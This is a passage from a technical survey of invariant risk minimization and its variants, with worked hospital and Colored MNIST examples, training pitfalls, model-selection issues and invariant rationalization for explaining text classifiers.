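- The environmental features are Gaussian with mean y·μ_e, which varies between environments.

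The model receives invariant and environmental features mixed together, as in a photograph. Suppose the mixture and the representation are both linear. If the number of environments E exceeds the number of environmental features d_e, then, apart from rare exceptions, every non-trivial solution that meets the IRM condition uses only invariant features. If E ≤ d_e and the means μ_e are linearly independent, some solution that meets the condition uses environmental features and has a lower error than the best invariant predictor.

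For example, let two environmental features have means (y, 2y) in one hospital and (2y, y) in another, with variance 1 each. Their sum has mean 3y and variance 2 in both hospitals, so the same classifier is optimal in both. If the only invariant feature has mean y and variance 1, and the two labels are equally common, a classifier using that feature misclassifies 16% of patients, while one using the sum misclassifies 1.7%. A predictor that ignores the invariant feature therefore meets the IRM condition and has a much lower error. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such purely environmental solutions exist whenever E ≤ d_e and the environmental features are informative enough. Adding a third hospital with means (y, y) would rule out this solution.

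The requirement in Rosenfeld and colleagues is far weaker than the one in the theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues, which depends on the size of the raw input. For pictures with d = 10,000 pixels and a representation with r = 10 components, the theorem's bound on the number of environments, d − r + d/r, is 10,990. If the pictures contain 100 environmental features, Rosenfeld and colleagues require only 101 environments, though that is still more than most data sets have.

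Two hospitals weren't enough in the three-variable example, even though it has only one effect of the outcome, because the distribution of exposure also changed. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume that the invariant features keep the same distribution. If both hospitals have s² = 1 and differ only in test precision, exposure is the only nonzero predictor with zero penalty. The reverse is true of ICP, which reports nothing for those two hospitals because the empty set passes, so environments that suit one method may not suit another.

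For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that looks invariant during training and behaves like ERM elsewhere:

1. Draw a ball around the average environmental features of each label in each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all its cases.
2. Inside the balls, use only the invariant features.
3. Outside them, use all features, as ERM would.

With 1,000 environmental features and balls whose radius is 22% larger than the typical distance of a case from its average, fewer than 3 in 100 trillion training cases fall outside the balls. The penalty is so small that no one could tell this model from the invariant one using a realistic sample. But nearly all cases from a sufficiently different hospital fall outside the balls, so the model treats them as ERM would. If the environmental features there are correlated with the label strongly enough in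 the opposite direction, the model can misclassify more than 97% of those cases.

This proves that a low penalty can't guarantee invariance in new environments. It doesn't show that training would find such a model, which needs a sharp boundary around the training data. Kamath and colleagues also point out that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation in effect memorize them. Where environments overlap heavily, the result is weaker evidence of what IRMv1 will do.

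### Comparing errors between environments

*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) shows that better optimization can't fix IRMv1 in the example by Kamath and colleagues. The wrong predictor, which uses color as well as the digit, has zero penalty and a lower average error than the predictor that uses only the digit, so it scores better however the two goals are weighted. The paper's repair adds a penalty on differences in error between environments.

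Chen and colleagues therefore add a third goal, reducing the variance of the error across environments, which David Krueger and colleagues had proposed as V-REx. For α = 0.1 and training environments with β = 0.11 and 0.4, half the squared error of the wrong predictor is 0.12 in the first environment and 0.22 in the second, while that of a predictor using only the digit is 0.18 in both. Chen and colleagues prove that the combined conditions recover IRM's invariant predictors for every α in these two-feature environments.

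A variance penalty can also fix the hospital example, because exposure has an error of 1 in both hospitals, while the wrong predictor has errors of 0.51 and 0.37. But the variance of those two errors is only 0.005, and exposure's total error is 1.12 higher, so the penalty would need a weight of about 225 before it favored exposure.

The repair also brings back a limitation that IRM was designed to avoid. If the unexplained part of the damage has variance 1 in one hospital and 2 in the other, predictions from exposure have errors of 1 and 2, and the added penalty counts against exposure even though it is the true cause. Comparing errors therefore makes sense only if the analyst has reason to think the noise in the outcome is the same in every environment.

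### Reversing the condition

Huh and Baidya, in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), attribute the failure of IRMv1 to the way it compares environments. It checks each one separately against a standard that itself changes with the environment, so passing everywhere doesn't imply that the environments agree. They instead compare the environments directly and reverse the roles of prediction and outcome. Their method, MRI, requires the mean of Φ given Y to be the same everywhere. The practical version requires only that

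E_e[ΦY] is the same for all e.

For linear models, this condition is linear in the weights, so it lacks the extra solutions that the quadratic equations above have. In an example with one invariant feature, one spurious feature and two environments, IRMv1 again had a wrong solution with a lower training error than the right one, while MRI's only solution was the right one. Huh and Baidya also prove that the practical version removes all spurious features in linear problems if there are more environments than spurious features and the environments differ enough.

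However, Huh and Baidya assume that the outcome has the same distribution in every environment. In the three-variable example, the variance of damage is 2 in one hospital and 5 in the other. For exposure, E[ΦY] is 1 in the first and 4 in the second, so the true cause fails the condition. Only multiples of X2 − X1 satisfy it, and the best of these is about 0.62·(X2 − X1). If two workers have the same test result, this model predicts less damage for the one with more exposure. They also write the condition as equality of E[(Y − Φ)Y], which is equivalent when the outcome's distribution doesn't change. Exposure satisfies this version in the example, but so does the ERM model, which has a lower error.

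Whether to use IRM's condition or the reversed one depends on how the data arise. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, divide features into those that unstable factors affect and those they don't. In photographs of the retina, the disease causes the visible damage, while lighting or worn cameras affect the picture. The stable features then have the same distribution given the disease, which is the reversed condition that MRI uses. When doctors predict a disease from tests that reflect both its causes and its effects, the disease can have the same distribution given its direct causes, which fits IRM. In a third kind of problem, only the distribution of the stable features is certain to stay the same. Wang and Veitch note that these invariance conditions often contradict one another, so an analyst can't avoid choosing by imposing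 all of them.

### Limiting information and extrapolating the penalty

Huh and Baidya also mention a 2021 proposal by Kartik Ahuja and colleagues to combine IRM with an information bottleneck, a limit on how much information the representation retains. The limit is meant to make the model drop features it doesn't need. A simple version penalizes the variance of Φ, but this doesn't fix the hospital example. When IRMv1's penalty is zero, the error in each hospital is E[Y²] − E[Φ²], so reducing the variance of Φ by one unit raises the error by one unit. If the variance penalty has a weight below 1, the wrong predictor still has the lowest total loss. If the weight is above 1, the zero predictor does. The variance of the exposure predictor lies between theirs, so no weight makes its loss lower than both.

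Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that a low training error keeps IRMv1's penalty small. If the total error across training environments is at most δ, the penalty in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L measures how quickly the error's derivative changes with w. With squared error, L = 2E[Φ²]. For outcomes of +1 and −1 and predictions of similar size, a total error of 0.001 therefore limits the penalty to about 0.004. A network large enough to fit the training data almost perfectly can thus keep the penalty small while relying on spurious features.

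Yoshida and Slavakis make two changes. They square the derivative for each case before averaging, which gives

J_e = E_e[ (dℓ/dw)² ] at w = 1, where ℓ is the error on a single case.

This prevents positive and negative derivatives from cancelling. Yoshida and Slavakis then combine the J_e with weights that add up to 1 but may be negative, and train against the worst combination. Negative weights imitate environments beyond the range of those observed. Another version adds the variance of the J_e to their sum. They report that their method was consistently more accurate and better calibrated than other versions of IRM on synthetic and image data.

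These results concern prediction, and the new penalty is still lower for the wrong predictor in the three-variable example. With squared error, J_e = 4E_e[(Φ − Y)²Φ²], which is 4 and 16 for exposure in the two hospitals and 3.0 and 6.8 for the wrong predictor. The wrong predictor therefore has a smaller sum, variance and worst combination. Squaring before averaging also penalizes the unavoidable noise in the outcome, and exposure leaves more of that noise unexplained. The method may still help when the outcome has little noise and the main danger is that the network overfits the training data.

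### What has held since

The counterexamples from 2020 and 2021 are mathematical results, so newer networks don't overturn them. Later objectives avoid some of the counterexamples by adding assumptions about the noise or the distribution of the outcome, but those assumptions may be false in a given data set. Slavutsky and Blei's 2026 model instead gives up invariance so that it can predict well when environments affect the outcome.

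Results in practice are also mixed. Wang and Veitch wrote in 2022 that none of the invariance methods they surveyed consistently beat ERM under realistic changes of environment. Yoshida and Slavakis wrote in 2025 that versions of IRM often fail to outperform well-tuned ERM, but they cite a 2020 comparison for this. Chen and colleagues report better results on six realistic data sets after combining IRMv1 with V-REx and adjusting the weights automatically during training. Higher accuracy in new environments is evidence that a model relies less on features that are unstable there, but the features it uses may still be effects of the outcome.

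## Training choices that change which features look invariant

The objective itself caused the wrong predictors in the previous section, so perfect training on unlimited data would also have produced them. But careless training can make a model rely on the wrong features even when the objective suits the problem. Researchers mostly study this on Colored MNIST, the handwritten digits with misleading colors, where they know that the digit is the right feature and the color is spurious.

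### How Colored MNIST works

Arjovsky and colleagues built the data set in three steps:

1. Label an image 0 if it shows a digit from 0 to 4, and 1 if it shows a digit from 5 to 9.
2. Flip 25% of the labels at random.
3. Color the image red or green to match its label, but use the wrong color for 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

Because of the flipped labels, a model that identifies every digit correctly is right 75% of the time in every environment. A model that uses only color is right 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test environment.

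| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization (IRM) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM relied much less on color than ERM did, but this result depended on how the team trained the networks and chose among them. The team trained with a weak penalty for 190 steps, then switched to a very large one. They tried many random settings and, as Kamath and colleagues point out, kept the network with the highest worst-case accuracy across three environments, including the test environment.

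### A perfect fit makes the penalty vanish

As the previous section showed, a low training error keeps IRMv1's penalty small. If a large network's prediction Φ equals the outcome Y in every training case, the derivative that IRMv1 penalizes, D_e = 2 · E_e[Φ · (Φ − Y)], is zero on the training data from every environment e. The training error is also zero, so the whole objective is at its minimum, whatever features the network uses.

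In the three-variable example, a network could predict damage from the test result, which is an effect of the damage, and memorize a correction for each training patient. Its penalty would be zero, but its prediction for a new patient would depend on the test result, because it has no memorized correction for that patient.

Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that overfitting affects the original IRM problem as well as IRMv1. If a predictor has zero error in an environment, no other predictor can do better there, so it meets IRM's condition automatically. With yes-or-no outcomes, the error often only approaches zero, so the penalty can still favor some solutions over others. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) shows that among linear models that separate the training labels perfectly, IRMv1's penalty favors those with a large margin, a wide gap between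 the two groups. A spurious feature can easily provide a wider gap than the true cause.

Lin and colleagues trained ordinary networks on Colored MNIST and measured an invariance penalty without using it in training. They also measured the share of test images whose predicted label could change if the color changed. The networks learned the color first and the digit later. As they began to memorize the training images, the penalty fell to nearly zero, but 60% to 70% of the predictions still depended on color. The penalty fell sooner in larger networks and with fewer training images.

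When models were trained with invariance penalties, the penalties also fell to zero, but 20% to 40% of predictions still depended on color. The table shows test accuracy for different numbers of training images.

| Training images | ERM | IRMv1 | Bayesian IRM | ERM without color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10.8% | 67.5% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| 20,000 | 13.6% | 58.7% | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| 10,000 | 18.2% | 35.6% | 66.4% | 67.0% |
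| 5,000 | 21.0% | 26.2% | 60.0% | 64.2% |

With 5,000 images, IRMv1 was hardly better than ERM. V-REx, another method, penalizes differences in error between environments. With 10,000 images, widening the network from 64 to 1,024 hidden units lowered its accuracy from 55.2% to 32.4%. *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a basic conflict, since large networks are easier to train but IRM does not benefit from the extra parameters as ERM does.

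Standard remedies for memorization help only partly. With 10,000 images, weight decay at a strength of 0.01, which pulls a network's weights toward zero, raised IRMv1's test accuracy from 22% to 50%. At a strength of 0.1, the network stopped learning and was about 50% accurate in both training and testing, the same as guessing. Stopping training early added about one point to the best of these results.

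Bayesian IRM replaces the single predictor on top of the representation with a probability distribution over plausible predictors. It estimates one distribution from each environment's data and one from the pooled data. The penalty is how much better each environment's own distribution fits that environment's data than the pooled one does. When there is little data, the distributions stay broad, so a single predictor that happens to fit perfectly has less influence. The method took 1.5 times as long to train as IRMv1 on Colored MNIST and 1.1 times as long with a larger image network.

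Lin and colleagues also present a linear experiment as evidence about overfitting. It has the same causal order as the three-variable example, with two causes and two effects of the outcome. When they reduced the sample from 5,000 to 500, IRMv1's squared error in a new environment rose from 2.2 to 13.8, and Bayesian IRM's rose from 1.8 to 3.9. But a linear model with four features can't memorize 500 noisy outcomes, so the larger errors must have another cause, such as random error in the estimated penalty.

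An analyst can recognize memorization when the penalty is near zero and the model fits the training data better than the noise in the outcome should allow. No rule based only on digit and color can exceed 85% accuracy in the two training environments combined. ERM's 87.4% therefore suggests that the network had already memorized some flipped labels, and IRMv1 without weight decay reached 95% on the smaller sample. In real data the ceiling is unknown, but the analyst can recompute the error and the penalty on new patients from the same hospitals. The penalty becomes informative again because memorization doesn't improve predictions for these patients.

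The penalty on the training data is also a poor guide for choosing between models. When Yoshida and Slavakis compared versions of Bayesian IRM over the last 50 rounds of training on Colored MNIST, the versions reduced the training penalty about equally well but differed noticeably in the test environment.

### The weight of the penalty

As the previous section showed, a penalty weight λ near zero gives nearly the same model as ERM, and a very large λ can leave only the zero predictor. A suitable value lies between these extremes and differs between data sets.

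The right value of λ even depends on the units of measurement. Suppose an analyst records exposure, damage and test results in units ten times as large, so that every number is a tenth of what it was. The squared error and the derivative D_e both become 100 times smaller, but the penalty is the square of D_e, so it becomes 10,000 times smaller. λ then has to be 100 times larger to produce the same model. A value copied from a published experiment is therefore of little use unless the outcome has a similar scale.

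A model that is too simple can look like one trained with too large a λ. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example Y = X², where X is Gaussian with mean zero and a variance that differs between environments. X is the only cause of Y, but the only invariant predictor proportional to X is zero, because a straight line can't represent the relation. The model would need to be able to fit a curve, so lowering λ would not help.

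If predictions hardly vary between patients, the penalty is probably too strong or the model too simple. A model almost identical to the ERM model suggests that the penalty is too weak, though ERM may simply have had little spurious information to use. To tell these cases apart, an analyst can train with a wide range of penalty weights λ and check whether the selected features stay the same across a broad middle range.

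### What the network has learned before the penalty starts

A penalty can select only from the features that the network computes. If a network in the three-variable example uses the test result but not exposure, its prediction is b·X2. The best value of b is 0.67 in one hospital and 0.95 in the other, so the penalty is zero only when b = 0. A strong penalty then removes the test result and leaves the network with no predictor, even though exposure would have been an invariant one.

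Even when both features are available, the result can depend on the starting point. Suppose the prediction is aX1 + bX2, and training takes small downhill steps with λ so large that the penalty almost entirely determines their direction. The penalty is zero at four separate points (a, b), and the steps lead to one of them.

| Starting weights (exposure, test result) | Final predictor |
|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0 |
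| (0.9, 0.1) | X1 |
| (0.38, 0.62), the ERM model | 0.603·X1 + 0.444·X2 |

All three runs use the same data, objective and λ. One run ends at exposure, the true cause, only because it started nearby. Choosing the run with the lowest training objective would discard it, because the last predictor in the table has a lower error. Arjovsky and colleagues warned about this sensitivity to the starting point in 2019, noting that the objective can have several separate solutions even for linear models.

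Analysts therefore usually train without a strong penalty first, so that the network learns some features before the penalty selects among them. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the network learned the color first, then the digit, and later memorized individual images. The network may have learned only color if the penalty starts too early, and may already fit its training data almost perfectly if it starts too late. Chen and colleagues found that IRMv1 usually needed an exhaustive search over λ and the number of pretraining rounds to reach its best accuracy on a modified Colored MNIST.

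Training schedules also complicate comparisons between methods. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), Kartik Ahuja and colleagues kept the switch at step 190 and trained IRM for 1,000 steps and ERM for about 118,000, because ERM learned more slowly at the same learning rate. The longer run ensured that ERM had converged, but the shorter one may have kept IRM from memorizing, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the penalty from that of training time.

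According to Chen and colleagues, *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (Zhang et al., 2022) proposes constructing diverse initial features, which makes results in new environments more stable. This widens the range of features the penalty can select, but it doesn't correct a penalty that favors the wrong one.

The clearest sign that features depend on a network's starting weights is that they change with the random seed, which determines those weights. If accuracy changes sharply when the penalty starts a little earlier or later, that suggests the result depends on the schedule. An analyst who trains only once can't see either sign. Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence than disagreement, because every run may learn the same easy spurious feature first.

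### Penalties that discard real causes

A strong penalty can also remove features that belong in an invariant set. Suppose damage depends on exposure and smoking, which are independent and have variance 1. Both true slopes are 1 in each hospital. In the samples, the slope for exposure happens to be exactly 1 in both hospitals, while the slope for smoking is 0.9 in one and 1.1 in the other. For a prediction a·exposure + b·smoking, the penalty is zero if

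a² + b² = a + 0.9b and a² + b² = a + 1.1b.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives b = 0, so the only nonzero predictor with zero penalty uses exposure alone. With a very large λ, training drops smoking, a direct cause, because of a chance difference between the samples.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DivIL*, call the loss of real invariant features "over-invariance". They define a subset of the invariant features as over-invariant if it predicts the outcome as well as the full set in training but not in the test environment. They expect over-invariance when there are few environments or the penalty is strong.

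Wang and colleagues tested IRMv1 and V-REx on artificial data with two classes, eight invariant features and eight spurious ones. Each invariant feature averaged +10 in one class and −10 in the other. The features came in pairs with standard deviations of 5, 3, 1 and 0.1. After training, they set all features except one pair to zero and measured the size of the network's internal representation. Averaged over ten seeds, the networks responded much more strongly to some invariant pairs than to others.

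This shows that the networks used the invariant features unequally, but not that the penalty caused this. Even a single feature from the noisiest pair classifies about 98% of cases correctly, because the class averages lie two standard deviations on either side of zero. A network trained by any method could therefore make little use of the remaining features once a few had made the error small. Training an ERM model on the same data would help show how much of the effect comes from the penalty.

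Wang and colleagues also studied networks that classify graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. The invariance methods tended to select only part of the structure that determined the label. If a graph contained several such structures, the methods usually selected only one. An explanation that listed only the selected part would correctly identify a stable feature but wrongly suggest that the rest didn't matter.

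Their remedy, DivIL, adds a training task that uses no labels. The network learns to represent two randomly altered copies of the same input similarly, which encourages it to keep more detail. This task can also preserve spurious detail, so the method sets part of the representation to zero. Wang and colleagues report that DivIL improved existing invariance methods on 12 datasets of text, images and graphs. Better accuracy in new environments suggests the networks recovered something useful, but doesn't show that every recovered feature is a cause.

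An analyst can suspect over-invariance when, as λ grows, a feature with strong support from other evidence disappears and the error on unseen patients from the training hospitals rises. Dropping the test result in the original example would also raise the error, so the analyst needs to check whether the dropped feature's relation to the outcome differs between hospitals by more than chance.

### Choosing settings on the test environment

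All these choices tempt an analyst to try many settings and keep the one that does best in the test environment. But that environment then helps select the features, so good performance there isn't independent evidence that the training environments were enough to find them.

Suppose an unreliable method learns the digit in one run out of ten and the color in the other nine. An analyst who tries 20 settings has an 88% chance of getting at least one digit model (1 − 0.9²⁰). The analyst will identify it by testing on the environment with reversed colors, and the published accuracy will make the method look successful. Someone who applies the method to new data without such a test environment will get the color model nine times out of ten.

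Arjovsky and colleagues' 66.9% therefore shows that some setting of IRM can largely ignore color, but not that an analyst could have found that setting from the training environments. Kamath and colleagues used random settings instead, and IRMv1 still beat ERM on the original task. But when they used the training environments to choose a model, it did notably worse in the test environment than always predicting zero.

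Ordinary validation fails here because it selects the color model. On images held out from each training environment, the color model is right 85% of the time and the digit model 75%. Training on one environment and validating on the other doesn't help, because color is right 80% of the time even in the less favorable one. Held-out data can reveal a spurious feature only if they include an environment where it predicts poorly.

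In the hospital example, exposure would have a squared error of 1 at a third hospital with a poor test, compared with 2.1 for the wrong predictor. The analyst can use that hospital to choose λ and the schedule, but it then counts as training data. An independent evaluation would need a fourth hospital that played no part in these choices.

### DomainBed and later comparisons

Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote IRM, addressed this problem in 2020 with DomainBed, a collection of data sets with explicit rules for choosing a method's settings. Under one rule, the analyst sets aside part of the data from each training environment and keeps the settings that do best on those data. According to Kamath and colleagues' summary, ERM with the networks and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) of the time was as good as the best existing methods for new environments.

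The result is a historical baseline and does not establish how later methods perform, but because of it, a new method now has to beat an equally well-tuned ERM model. Chen and colleagues later changed the selection rule to weigh training error against the invariance penalties, which improved the accuracy of the selected models by up to 10% across three DomainBed data sets.

*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) compares versions of IRM by their calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Several versions had improved accuracy in new environments, but it remained unclear how invariant their features were.

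In the more recent 2026 Waterbirds experiment by Zhou, Li and colleagues, described earlier, IRM beat ERM on the worst-served group by 6 points when bird and background were strongly linked, and by 2 points when they were not. This supports a modest benefit where a strong spurious feature exists, but one set of photographs doesn't settle whether invariance methods generally beat well-tuned ERM.

### Testing a pipeline on known features

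Because real data rarely come with a list of the true causes, it helps to run the whole training procedure on artificial data first. Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, published small problems for this purpose. Each has five invariant and five spurious features, and three environments with 10,000 cases each:

- Causes and effects: predict a number from its causes and its effects, as in the three-variable example.
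- Cows and camels: classify animals from an invariant feature with very small values and a background feature with values about 100 times as large.
- Small margin: classify cases from invariant features that separate the classes narrowly and spurious features that usually separate them widely.

Each problem also has a scrambled version that mixes the ten features so that a method has to learn a representation. Aubin and colleagues shuffle the spurious features between cases in the test data, so a model that relies on them makes large errors.

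The table compares ERM and IRMv1 with ANDMask, which changes a weight only when most environments would move it in the same direction. Each method was tried with 20 random settings, and the table reports the one with the lowest validation error in the training environments. Results are averaged over the three environments. The last column shows a model trained on data with the spurious features shuffled.

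| Problem | ERM | IRMv1 | ANDMask | Spurious features shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects (squared error) | 13.4 | 11.2 | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Cows and camels (share wrong) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Small margin (share wrong) | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0 |

IRMv1 and ANDMask came close to the best possible result only on the first problem. Their failures had different causes. On the small-margin problem, both methods did well once there were about six environments, one more than the number of spurious features, so their failure with three environments was mainly due to a lack of diversity. ANDMask also stopped working when the features were scrambled, but IRMv1 did not.

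On the cow problem, a model could classify every case correctly using the invariant features, but only with very large weights, which gradient-based training and weight decay both work against. The way settings were chosen may also have contributed to the failures, because the spurious features were still useful in the validation data.

A method can also pass a test because the test suits it. In *A Call for Better Unit Testing for Invariant Risk Minimisation*, Xiao and Madhyastha (2021) varied the strength of the relations in the cause-and-effect problem. When they drew the true weights at random with a scale of 0.35, IRM did better than ERM in all four versions of the problem. With a scale of 0.1, ERM did better in all four. They suggest that IRMv1 works best when the true weights are close to 1, the value at which it fixes its own predictor, and that a poorly tuned λ may contribute. Weaker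 relations also leave less spurious information in the effects, so using them improves ERM's predictions less. Analysts who build such a test should therefore match the scale, noise, sample size and number of environments of the real data, and repeat the test with several values of each.

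## Checking that the model uses the feature

Suppose a clinic uses the pooled model from the three-variable example, which predicts damage as 0.38 times exposure plus 0.62 times the test result. An analyst runs invariant causal prediction (ICP) on data from the two hospitals and correctly reports exposure as the only invariant feature, but the clinic's model relies mostly on the test result. The analyst would have reported the same feature whatever model the clinic used, because ICP uses only the data.

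If the analyst trains a second model with an invariance method and finds that it uses exposure, that doesn't show that the clinic's model uses exposure too. When features are strongly correlated, two models can give similar predictions for most patients and still use different features. The analyst has to test the clinic's model itself to find out which features it relies on, which is a separate question from whether those features are stable or causal. Another option is to replace the clinic's model with one that has to select its explanation before it predicts.

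### Invariant rationalization

A rationale is a part of an input, such as a sentence, selected to explain a prediction. In the standard design, a generator network selects some words from a text, and a predictor network receives only those words. Training both networks for accuracy favors the rationale that provides the most information about the outcome. This is called the maximum mutual information criterion.

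*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows why this criterion can select the wrong words. In its example, X1, X2, X3 and Y are each 0 or 1. X1 causes Y, Y causes X2, and X3 depends on X1 and X2. Each feature agrees with Y in 90% of cases, so the criterion does not favor X1, the cause, over the other two.

In a second environment, X1 equals 1 in 60% of cases instead of 50%. The probability that Y = 1 is still 0.9 when X1 = 1, but it rises to 0.926 when X2 = 1 and to 0.912 when X3 = 1. Comparing the environments can therefore identify X2 and X3 as the wrong features, but only with enough data. Detecting the change for X2 with 80% probability would take about 1,900 cases with X2 = 1 from each environment.

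The method of Chang and colleagues uses this difference. It trains three networks:

- The first predictor sees the rationale Z and minimizes its average error L_i.
- The second predictor sees Z and the environment E, and minimizes its average error L_e.
- The generator selects Z to minimize L_i + λ·h(L_i − L_e), where h is an increasing function such as h(t) = t.

If knowing the environment helps the second predictor, the relation between the rationale and the outcome differs between environments, and the training objective penalizes the generator. With unlimited data and sufficiently flexible predictors, the gap L_i − L_e is zero exactly when Y is independent of E given Z. ICP tests this condition. For yes-or-no outcomes, it is also the condition of invariant risk minimization (IRM), because the mean of such an outcome determines its whole distribution.

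Chang and colleagues randomly split 25,000 training film reviews into two environments. They added a misleading cue by inserting a comma at the start of most positive reviews and a period at the start of most negative ones. The cue matched the label in 90% of reviews in one environment and 70% in the other, but in only 10% and 30% of the test reviews. The standard method included the inserted punctuation in 78% of its rationales and was 72% accurate on the test reviews. The invariant method never included it and was 87% accurate.

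This was a favorable test because the two environments differed only in the cue, and the team chose the settings on validation reviews in which the cue was useless. The weight λ also matters. A rationale consisting only of the punctuation lowers the prediction error (cross-entropy) from 0.69 to 0.50 and has a gap of 0.03. With h(t) = t, λ must therefore be about 6 before selecting nothing gives the generator a lower loss than selecting the punctuation.

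The beer reviews were more realistic. Reviewers describe and rate a beer's appearance, aroma and palate, and the ratings are strongly correlated, so praise for the taste also predicts a good aroma rating. Chang and colleagues used linear regression to predict each aspect's rating from the other aspects. The quarter of reviews with the smallest errors formed one training environment, and the next quarter formed the other. The validation reviews came from the half with the largest errors, where the aspects were least correlated.

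The table shows validation accuracy and agreement with human annotators for rationales of 20 words. F1 is high only if annotators marked most of the selected words and the method selected most of the marked ones. The three-player method adds a network that predicts the label from the unselected words and trains the generator to make that network fail.

| Method | Appearance: accuracy, F1 | Aroma: accuracy, F1 | Palate: accuracy, F1 |
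|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.7%, 12.3 | 78.9%, 34.3 | 77.1%, 21.6 |
| Three-player | 82.6%, 14.5 | 83.0%, 35.8 | 79.8%, 22.6 |
| Invariant | 81.3%, 53.5 | 81.9%, 42.6 | 80.5%, 48.0 |

For appearance, the three-player method was slightly more accurate than the invariant one, but its rationales rarely matched the annotations, so accuracy does not reliably show whether a rationale is about the right aspect. The invariant method also had the highest F1 for rationales of 10 and 30 words, except for aroma at 10 words, where the three-player method scored 0.2 points higher.

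Chang and colleagues formed the beer environments using the regression error, which depends on the rating the model has to predict. The split can therefore also change how the aroma text relates to the aroma rating. They mention the brand of beer as another possible environment, which would avoid this problem.

### What a rationale guarantees

The predictor receives only the selected words. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) explains that this ensures those words were responsible for the classification. The guarantee doesn't depend on invariance. If a standard model selects a comma and predicts a positive review, the comma is a faithful explanation of the prediction, even though it has nothing to do with the film.

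*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a stronger guarantee, "certification of exclusion", under which the unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction. This is true of the predictor but not of the whole system. The generator reads the full text, so an unselected word can still affect the prediction by changing which words the generator selects.

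The invariance penalty lets us also claim that the selected words have the same relation to the label in every training environment, though the strength of this claim depends on the quality of the environments. If annotators agree with the selection, we can add that the words discuss the right aspect, but that doesn't make them a cause of the rating. According to Chang and colleagues, the reviewers rated the beers they wrote about. The smell of a beer then probably led to both the sentence about it and the rating, so rewriting the sentence would not have changed the rating.

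### Correlations created by the selection

Because the generator sees the whole text, it can also create a correlation that the data do not contain. Suppose every review contains both commas and periods, so their presence does not help predict the label. The generator could learn to select a period from positive reviews and a comma from negative ones. The predictor would then get every label right from the punctuation alone.

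Liu, Niu and colleagues studied this problem in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025), using beer reviews from which other researchers had removed the known misleading correlations. They trained a generator only to select about 10% of each review, with no reward for accuracy, then trained a predictor on the selected words. This predictor reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to that of a predictor trained on full reviews. When they gave the same selected words to the full-review predictor, its accuracy was about 58%. They conclude that the words contained little real sentiment and that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns.

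The experiment is weaker evidence that selection created a correlation than it first appears. The first predictor did much worse on validation reviews, but if the generator's selections had revealed the label, they would have done so in new reviews too. The training set had about 30,000 reviews averaging 144 words, and each selection contained about 14 words, enough for a network to memorize many reviews individually. The full-text predictor may also have done badly partly because it had never seen such fragments.

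Liu, Wang and colleagues demonstrated the problem more clearly by deliberately starting the generator in a state where its selections gave away the label, then training the standard method as usual on palate reviews. As they increased this initial leak in three steps, the explanations' F1 score fell from 42.7 to 10.8 and then 8.8, while the model's accuracy rose from 83.9% to 84.1% and then 87.6%.

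To detect such patterns, Liu, Niu and colleagues train an attacker, a second generator that selects words from each review to make the predictor choose the wrong label. If the predictor treats a period as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can easily find one in a negative review, but if the predictor relies on real praise, the attacker will often find none there. The attacker succeeded very often against the standard method.

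The correction trains the predictor to give each label a probability of one half when it sees the attacker's selection. A mixed review may contain real praise despite a negative label, so this could also teach the predictor to ignore useful words. Liu, Niu and colleagues calculate what happens if the generator selects a phrase from positive reviews and the attacker selects it from negative ones. The predictor's confidence that the phrase is positive settles at

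1 − P₂ / (2(P₁ + P₂)),

where P₁ and P₂ are the shares of positive and negative reviews that contain the phrase. If the phrase is equally common in both, the confidence is 0.75. The team offers this as reassurance that real praise keeps its meaning, but the same formula applies to a period. The correction therefore doesn't fully remove a meaningless pattern that the generator keeps selecting. It does make real praise more attractive, because a phrase ten times as common in positive reviews reaches a confidence of 0.95.

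The attacker's success rate fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. F1 rose in all nine combinations of beer aspect and rationale length, by 0.9 to 9.0 points. On hotel reviews about service, F1 rose from 33.5 to 47.1, while accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.0%. The text experiments used a single random seed, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance.

### Rationales without environments

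Two other methods look for causal rationales without dividing the data into environments. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, score each selected word by how necessary and sufficient it is for the label. For word j, the score is the probability that the label would be y with the word selected and would not be y without it, leaving the other selections unchanged. If the text contains all relevant information and selecting a word never makes the correct label less likely, the score equals

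P(Y = y | word j selected) − P(Y = y | word j not selected),

with the text and the other selections held fixed. Training rewards selections with high scores.

The method estimates both probabilities with its own predictor, so the score measures how much that predictor depends on the word. If the predictor has learned to rely on a comma, the comma can score highly too. Consistent with this, when the team inserted punctuation that matched the label in 80% of reviews, the method still selected it in 37.9% of cases for aroma and 3.0% for palate. The standard method selected it in 97.4% and 55.7%, and invariant rationalization in 40.3% and 7.2%, so invariant rationalization's perfect result on film reviews doesn't carry over to every data set.

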